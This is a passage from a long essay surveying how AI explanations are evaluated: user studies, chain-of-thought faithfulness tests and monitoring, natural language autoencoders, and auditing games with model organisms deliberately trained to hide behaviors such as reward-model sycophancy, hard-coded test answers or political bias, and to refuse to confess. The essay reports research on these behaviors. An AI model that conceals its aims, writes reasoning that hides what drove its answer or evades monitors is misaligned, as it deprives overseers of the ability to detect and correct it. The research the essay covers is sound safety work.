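One standard could still roughly substitute for the other if explanations that met one usually met both. Two thought experiments show what each standard would miss, and a few real experiments suggest how often those gaps matter.

### A true account that nobody can read

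If the supplier of the X-ray program gave the auditor one true sentence about each of the program's roughly seven million weights, the auditor would need almost ten years of full-time work to read them all at ten seconds a sentence.

The auditor could have software search the account for sentences about the corner of the image, but she would know to do this only if she already suspected the corner. If she asked for the ten most important sentences instead, someone would have to decide what counts as important. Those ten sentences could all be about the lungs and leave out the tag, and checking that each one is true would not reveal the omission.

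### A false account that works for a while

Now suppose the program reads images from a hospital's new scanner well and images from its old scanner badly. The old scanner serves the ward for patients over 70. The screen displays a note that the program is unreliable for patients over 70 because aging lungs are harder for it to read. That explanation is false, since only the scanner affects the program's accuracy.

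Of 100 patients, 20 are over 70. The program is right on 95 percent of images from the new scanner and 40 percent from the old one, while the radiologist is right on 75 percent from either. She follows the program unless an explanation gives her reason not to. Later the hospital moves the old scanner to a ward for 20 younger patients and scans the older patients with the new one.

| Correct readings out of 100 | Before the move | After the move |
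|---|---|---|
| Always following the program | 84 | 84 |
| Using the false note about age | 91 | 80 |
| Using a true note about the scanner | 91 | 91 |

Both notes would have scored the same in a user study before the move. Afterwards, the radiologist does worse with the false note than if she had simply followed the program. Studying the notes under different conditions, as a defender of utility might propose, would cover only the changes researchers think of, and someone who believed the false note would have had little reason to vary the scanner. A true account can also fail after a change if it leaves out something that starts to matter.

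### Whether explanations help people find faults

Faithful explanations ought to help people find faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling programs that identify animals. Participants saw photographs of dogs, a program's answers and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the program for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some programs had planted faults.

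One fault was a shortcut in the background. The researchers examined it separately in a network they had trained to distinguish birds from dogs. Every training image showed either a bird against the sky or a dog in a bamboo forest. The network told the two backgrounds apart 97 percent of the time when shown them without animals, so it had learned the shortcut. The saliency maps generally gave weight to the background, as faithful maps should.

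The participants were less decisive. With two kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound dog-breed program and 2 for one with the shortcut. With a third kind, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the shortcut program's maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected programs with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the answers were visibly wrong. Every participant saw a map, so the experiment does not show how much the maps added. The researchers also suspected that people might rely less on a program's answers when they knew the subject less well than they knew dogs.

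Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to the auditor's position. Their guiding example was an engineer who receives a program for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned one group about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only a dog-breed program's answers. Others also saw saliency maps, the training images that had most influenced an answer, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has defined. The median ratings were:

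| | Sound program, no warning | Sound program, warning | Faulty program, no warning | Faulty program, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty program. Even without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty program's rating from 4 to 3, which is a little more encouraging. But a 3 means the person was undecided, and people who saw the influential training images also gave sound programs a 3.

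Tests without participants help explain the weak results. When an image contained no tag, saliency maps gave no clear sign that a network relied on tags. When an image did contain one, the maps often highlighted it even for a network that ignored it. An auditor who had not thought of the tag could therefore miss the fault, and one who suspected it could wrongly conclude that a network relied on the tag. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can only test a concept that someone has thought to define. None of the methods reliably showed whether a network relied on a blurred background, a cue that is hard to see.

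*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. Such explanations would help auditors, but a person would still have to notice the traces that an unknown shortcut leaves in them.

In these studies, the maps for the bird-and-dog network would have passed a faithfulness test, even though maps of this kind left people unsure what to do. A user study alone would not have revealed the false alarms, because identifying them required knowing which networks really used the tag. The researchers learned this by adding the tag to images and counting how often each network's answer changed.

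### Teaching chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more hopeful case. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the game, plays better than any person and may use ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted some of these ideas from AlphaZero's activations and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

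AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and others it had considered but ranked lower, and searched for a direction in the activations that was stronger along the preferred one. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of a preferred and a lower-ranked continuation, they looked for a direction *v* such that:

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

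The dot stands for the usual weighted sum that measures how strongly a feature is present. Many directions may satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. This favors directions that involve few units. For ideas about avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They then kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play such positions, and only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

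The grandmasters learned from example positions and AlphaZero's moves in them, because the researchers found the ideas hard to put into words without oversimplifying. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that was the only way to keep its advantage.

After the teaching, the grandmasters' choices agreed with AlphaZero's more often. This is only suggestive, because the study compared just four people before and after the teaching. The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than a particular idea. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a case in which the learning failed.

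The study's tests on activations are evidence about a direction inside AlphaZero, while the players' scores are evidence about whatever idea each grandmaster formed from the examples. A grandmaster could find the right moves with an idea quite unlike AlphaZero's. That hardly matters to someone who wants to play better chess, but it would matter to someone who had to predict what AlphaZero would do in an unfamiliar kind of position.

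### Whether developers' tools need user studies

Biecek and Samek think reviewers should stop demanding user studies for every new explanation method. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers use some methods only to check a model while building it, so end users never see the results.
2. A study with the wrong participants misleads. Inexperienced medical students could give a false picture of a tool meant for expert radiologists.
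3. Demanding such studies makes advanced tools for developers harder to publish, and safe AI needs those tools.
4. A method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may be quite different for a lay user, a radiologist and a developer.

The first three premises are good reasons not to test a developer's tool on lay users, but the fourth is a reason to test it on developers. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) treats developers as users in this sense and describes suitable tests. In one, researchers show participants explanations for two models that perform about equally well, one of them faulty, and count how often participants choose the sound one. Developers' expertise doesn't make such tests unnecessary, since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment missed many planted faults.

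Biecek and Samek's position is strongest when nobody has to interpret the explanation. Suppose software uses an explanation to find the metal tag, removes the tag from the training images and retrains the X-ray program. The program's accuracy at a third hospital then measures the benefit, and a user study would add little. When a person must read the explanation and decide what to do, that person's judgment affects the result and needs testing too.

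### Whether explanation is human-centered by nature

Moshkovitz and colleagues view explainability as fundamentally about people, not as a property of the model alone. They assume that an explanation has value only if its users can understand it and act on it. Because people's needs differ, a researcher has to say whom an explanation is for. The explanation must usually be faithful too, but a correct one may still be too coarse to help. They conclude that researchers should test explanations on specific tasks, such as debugging or auditing, and test them with people far more often than they do now.

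A critic can accept all of this as an account of what makes an explanation valuable but deny that it determines what makes one true. The tag raises the program's score whether or not anyone understands why. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not really dispute this, since they list faithfulness as a separate requirement.

Their exemption for research aimed at scientific understanding is harder to apply, because a paper can include both a description of a circuit and a claim that the work will make AI safer. It seems fairer to judge each claim separately. Researchers can check the description by intervening on the model, but they need a study with auditors to check a claim that the work will help auditors.

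### Whether a huge model can have a short, true summary

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic difficulty in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubted that any explanation of a large model could be both faithful and short enough to use:

1. The weights that contain an advanced model's abilities take up terabytes.
2. People need an explanation they can hold in mind, ideally about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
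3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, engineers could probably replace the model with something far simpler.
4. A shorter description loses unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies.

One terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so the compression would be enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott cited a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to support the argument. After months of work, researchers found a group of units involved in one task, but those units did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

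The argument is convincing when applied to a paragraph meant to explain everything a model does, but auditors often ask narrower questions. An answer such as "Adding this tag raises the pneumonia score" is short, and a test can show that it is true. People also work with systems too large to hold in mind. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines by looking up the parts they need, which works only because other programmers organized the code for human readers.

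The fourth premise still holds after these replies. To know that a model has no dangerous behavior, an auditor needs an account that covers the unusual cases, and a list of short true statements can't guarantee that. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from broader patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can use to control a model's behavior. But a pattern labeled "honesty" is also a short summary. It may be more practical than a circuit, but it could still leave out the exceptions.

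### Judging research by the actions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that both fields might accept. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They grade research on how precisely it describes an action and how well it has shown that the action works. A claim such as "this could inform safety research" scores low on both. They rate the AlphaZero study highly on both because the researchers actually taught the players.

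The standard is demanding. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further, and not only with other interpretability methods. On AxBench, a benchmark they cite, those alternatives often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

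They set different criteria for different actions:

| Changing a model | Helping people use a model |
|---|---|
| Does the method beat ordinary alternatives? | Do people perform the task better? |
| Do interventions have the predicted effects? | Can they understand the explanation? |
| Does the finding hold in other models and settings? | Does the explanation stay stable when small details change? |
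| Does the change leave other behavior intact? | |

A third group of criteria concerns policy, such as whether a method makes safety audits cheaper and whether non-experts can follow the results.

Separate lists are better than a single score because a developer and a radiologist need different evidence. But only the list for changing a model includes faithfulness. The false note about patients over 70 would pass every test on the other list, because it improves decisions, is easy to understand and never varies. Adding a faithfulness test to that list for explanations presented as descriptions of the model would fix this.

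Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model really behaves. It is some evidence, but an intervention can succeed by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use. It is also hard to show that people would not have made the same decision without the finding, because this requires a comparison with similar people who never saw it.

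### Bau's defense of curiosity

Some interpretability researchers object to judging their work by its uses at all. In December 2025, the computer scientist David Bau defended research driven by curiosity at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Neel Nanda's case for "pragmatic interpretability" by telling the story of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful findings.

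*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, had argued that each project should have a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and a measurable task that stands in for it, such as finding the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one. It accepted projects that begin from curiosity, provided that researchers eventually test the results on such a task. A reader's comment on it came closer to Bau's position, suggesting that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around their later effects.

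Some examples from within the field support Bau's view. Orgad and colleagues describe how studies of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of language model, and how an exploratory account of where networks store facts led to methods for editing those facts. But like Newton and Darwin, these are remembered successes. Nobody has counted the exploratory projects that led to nothing useful, so the examples can't show how much of a research budget should go to curiosity-driven work.

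Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, because they never asked for every project to have an immediate use. The remaining dispute with Nanda is about when to demand a practical check. Checking too early could end a line of research before anyone sees its use, while checking too late could let researchers spend years on a mistake. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same subject, Nanda says that objective tasks help researchers avoid fooling themselves, but that even true findings are not necessarily useful. A study done out of curiosity may not need to be useful yet, but testing its findings for faithfulness is more important, because there is no application whose failure would show that they were wrong.

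## Explanations that the model gives in words

A language model can write reasons for its answers in ordinary sentences, which an image classifier can't do. HCI researchers and interpretability researchers had mostly studied different kinds of explanation, but now they often both study these written reasons. Users read them to decide whether to accept an answer, while safety researchers read them as evidence of how the model reached it.

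The main form of explanation in words is chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Suppose a model reads a written X-ray report and a note in which a colleague guesses that the patient has pneumonia. The model writes that the report describes consolidation in the left lung, which suggests pneumonia, and answers "pneumonia". The radiologist can check the image for consolidation. The reasoning doesn't mention the colleague's guess, and the auditor wants to know whether the model relied on it.

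### Planting a hint

She could find out whether the guess mattered by removing the note and asking again. Researchers test the faithfulness of chain of thought in much the same way:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

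In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 40 cases, or 30 percent. Some of the switches may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the model also switches to the hinted answer on four of the 100 questions when asked again without the hint, then about four of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

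The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that they showed a model can take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justifies the answer on other grounds. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that these models also acted on hints that their reasoning never mentioned. Mehta planted hints in more than 9,000 test cases and also found that models systematically underreport them (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2025).

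How often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint depends on the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reviews an earlier comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but that comparison used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. An auditor would want to know about the helpful hints too, since a model that finds leaked answers in its prompt may look more capable than it is.

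Other tests don't need hints. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer often stayed the same, so the model had probably not relied on those steps to reach it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard questions. If a model answers yes both to "Is the first tower taller than the second?" and to "Is the second taller than the first?", with a different argument each time, it probably wrote at least one argument to fit an answer it had already chosen. Reasoning models did better here as well, but were not entirely faithful.

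### Leaving something out

Reasoning that omits a hint may still be true in what it does say. In the pneumonia example, the model may have used both the consolidation and the colleague's guess but written down only the consolidation. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts such incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's calculations run through many parts of the network at once, so a short explanation has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other tests. Models also mentioned hints much more often when Zaman and Srivastava allowed them more computation.

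This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but it helps the auditor very little. She asked about the colleague's guess, and an account that leaves it out does not answer her question, even if every sentence in it is true. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant, so a model could mention every planted hint and still omit an influence that nobody suspected.

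### Whether chain of thought can still give a warning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chain of thought is neither sufficient nor necessary for trustworthy interpretability. It can mislead because fluent reasoning can differ from what the model computed, and researchers can study the computation directly without a chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, defends a more limited use, which is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something harmful. Writing out its reasoning improves a model's performance and puts more of the relevant computation into words that a person or another program can read. Korbak and colleagues are wary of text from models that reason only because they are prompted to, because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless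 as the rest of a model's output. They are more hopeful about models trained to reason.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a monitor doesn't need a full explanation. If a model writes that it will copy the answers from a hidden file, the monitor can raise an alarm without knowing how the network produced that sentence. The value of monitoring written reasoning also depends on how hard the task is. A model may answer a simple question without using its written reasoning, but a long task is harder to finish without writing down some of the steps. It is therefore much more reasonable to investigate a model because its text is alarming than to clear it because its text looks harmless.

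A model can also seem faithful and still be hard to monitor. *Lie to Me* describes research in which this happened because the models' reasoning omitted key factors, with large differences between model families. Monitorability can also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning therefore has to measure how much that reasoning reveals each time it develops a new model.

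### Reasoning text designed for users

HCI researchers ask whether the same text helps people catch mistakes. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format meant to make checking easier. A prompt instructed the model to divide its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, the assumptions behind it and a partial result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. They could also comment on a mistaken step, and the model would redo the rest. The format did not reduce the accuracy of the largest model tested, which solved 95.9 percent of a set of school-level math problems with it and 95.3 percent with ordinary chain of thought.

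Schröppel recruited 122 people online and excluded 42 who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the problems or answers. Of the 80 who remained, 37 saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary chain of thought. Each person checked four solutions, two of them wrong, and gave feedback on any that seemed wrong.

| | New format | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
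| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected | 36% | 60% |

The higher ratings for ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, though the tests were only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. The differences in trust, checking and correcting were not significant. For checking, the margin of error makes a benefit of much more than five percentage points unlikely. The correction rates are far less certain because they include only people who recognized at least one wrong solution, 13 with the new format and 24 with the ordinary one.

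As in the experiment on the fat content of meals, people's opinions were a poor guide to their performance. Schröppel suggests that length may have canceled out the benefits of the format, since the new text was about three times as long. The participants were also laypeople working on low-stakes problems.

The experiment did not test whether the steps were faithful. For a math problem, faithfulness hardly matters to the user, who can check the arithmetic however the model reached its answer. It would matter more for a decision that nobody can check step by step, such as whether to lend someone money. A researcher could adapt Lanham and colleagues' method to this format by changing one correct step to a wrong one. If the later steps and the answer stayed the same, they probably did not depend on the altered step.

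### Turning activations into sentences

Another way to get an explanation in words is to train a second model to describe the first model's activations. In an approach called LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained the second model to answer questions about them. The training requires activations for which researchers already know the right answers. For example, they might tell a chatbot to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and ask the second model what the chatbot is going to discuss. Karvonen and colleagues, who call such question-answering models activation oracles, found that the oracles did better if they first learned to reconstruct the surrounding text from activations, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains.

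However, a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle may give an answer that is only a plausible guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percent in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

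The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h*, the list of numbers at one layer for one word, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* as small as possible.

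The developers score the result by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

Score = 1 − (error of the reconstructions ÷ error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The developers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They also penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable, but they sound like thoughts partly because of Claude's guesses about how a model thinks.

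### Checking the sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models were passing information in a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely largely on the words' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also compared the descriptions with the target model's input text and found that many specific claims were false. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA produced a description that mentioned a source not in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more often true, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

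The researchers tested claims about what the model is thinking by intervening on its activations, because comparing a description with the text can't confirm such claims. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

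In another experiment, the model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations affected the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs, could respond to the change in the same way as a belief.

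### A description that identifies without explaining

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is to the reconstruction score, because a description can have enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

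They see the same problem in chain of thought. Developers reward reasoning text when it leads to a right answer and NLA descriptions when they lead to a good reconstruction, but neither reward requires a true account of the model's processing. People can also give fluent but mistaken reasons for what they do. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers could detect the mistake only because they had a separate record of the choice.

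The objection applies more to the score than to the experiments on rhymes and rewards, which tested the descriptions by intervention. But an auditor reading a new description has only the sentence, unless she runs such an experiment herself. Šekrst and Geld add that the advice to confirm findings independently is hardest to follow for hidden aims, where it matters most. They also worry about how the public will read the descriptions. The subtitle of Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text", which might lead a regulator to treat a description as testimony.

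### Can an NLA detect the hint?

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs with a version of the hint test. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. Another language model then read the NLA's description of the activation at that square and judged whether the square had influenced Qwen.

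NLAs got better at this early in training and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing gave them activations from more layers and from earlier words, which helped on most of their other tests but not on this one. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, the auditor can answer the question about the colleague's guess by removing the note, but not by getting better descriptions of the activations.

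NLAs did better with facts about the text. Qwen identified a blogger's age group, a book's period and a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text, so the descriptions revealed information that Qwen did not give when asked directly. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so NLAs had less to add on these questions for a model that strong.

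Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by having a language model judge reward true statements and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method rewards only claims that the judge can check, so it doesn't directly ensure that claims about the model's thinking are true.

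### Understanding a model by talking to it

All these methods produce a text that a person reads. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversation instead. In agentic interpretability, a language model works out what a person already knows and uses this to help them understand the model over several exchanges. It may offer explanations that the person did not think to ask for. This approach fits Miller's finding that a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes. The team comes from both fields and includes Been Kim, who wrote the 2017 paper with Finale Doshi-Velez on evaluating explanations, and Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability.

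One hypothetical example extends the experiment with chess grandmasters. Instead of only showing example positions, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, set puzzles at the right level, and answer questions as the player works through them.

This approach is incomplete because a conversation can miss important behavior that neither the person nor the model brings up. A deceptive model could steer the conversation away from such behavior. Kim and colleagues therefore think methods for inspecting a model's internals may be better for high-stakes work, such as searching for hidden aims. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its behavior. For example, it may handle long texts badly without being able to say so.

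They suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", in which a researcher changes a model's activations while asking it to explain what has changed. A model trying to deceive would have to keep its story consistent with what the researcher could see. A contradiction would be worth investigating but would not prove deception, because an honest model that lacks insight into itself could also give a wrong explanation.

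Evaluation is also difficult, because the person's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations are alike. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during early development, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. For the final test, they propose measuring whether people can predict what the model will do in new cases, or whether they get better at a task such as debugging it. The prediction test is especially useful because a model that learns what a person finds convincing could become more persuasive without explaining itself more accurately.

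## Auditing models with interpretability tools

Auditors are users of interpretability tools, so researchers can test these tools as HCI researchers test a radiologist's display, by comparing how many of a model's faults auditors find with and without them. To do this, researchers have to know what the faults are, so they train a language model to behave in an undesirable way and conceal it, then ask someone else to find the behavior. They call these test models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals.

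### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its aim was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the auditing game identified the model's objective by using sparse autoencoders to inspect which features were active. This was one of several techniques in the game. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

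The game is unusually direct evidence because people did a realistic audit and most of them succeeded. However, four teams are too few to show how much any one tool helped, and the same people cannot play again because they now know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off hard-coded test answers as solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers instilled each behavior by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalized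 confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every test model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
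|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

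The three best tools are all black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on some models and did harm on others:

| How the researchers trained the test model | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|
| On documents, with milder training against confession | +6.7 points |
| On conversations, with milder training | Less than 1 point either way |
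| On documents, with stricter training | −3.5 points |
| On conversations, with stricter training | −3.8 points |

The four effects nearly cancel out. Honesty steering pulls the average down; judging by the figures, the other four white-box tools together did about three points better than chat alone. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, were among the stronger tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 audits of that model with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it toward AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

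The scoring is generous because an auditor can submit ten suspicions without saying which one she believes. Every model in the set also has a hidden fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound model. This omission seems to matter, since models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have.

### When good evidence does not help the auditor

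Some tools looked good when the researchers judged their output directly but did not improve the agent's audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often used its tools poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a second model, the agent never tried it. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

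Some tools also distracted the auditing agents. Agents given Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them. Half of those with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviors that ordinary chat would normally have revealed.

Finally, the agent could have the right evidence but not see what it meant. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

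HCI researchers had seen much the same in people. In the apartment experiments, the model's numbers seem to have distracted participants. People choosing low-carbohydrate meals overlooked an ingredient that was missing from the AI system's list, and the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the planted faults. In each case the information was correct, or at least relevant, but it did not improve the decision.

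The comparison has limits. In most HCI experiments, an AI system proposes an answer and the explanation may persuade a person to accept it, whereas an auditor has to come up with one. The agent is also not a person, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

The most successful change in AuditBench was one that an HCI researcher might have suggested. Text completion alone did no better than chatting, but success rose by more than 20 points when a second model supplied the prompts and returned all the results together, using the same underlying technique. The white-box tools needed similar work, because the raw output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle was too long and noisy for the agent to use until the researchers filtered it.

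A tool can score well when tested on its own even if an auditor would miss the evidence it provides. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a language model to score an activation oracle's descriptions by their relevance to the true hidden behavior. A high score shows that a description contains relevant evidence, but an auditor who doesn't already know the behavior might overlook it.

### Test models that are too easy

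Tools may also do well because of how researchers make the test models. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found it should then come mostly from the training method.

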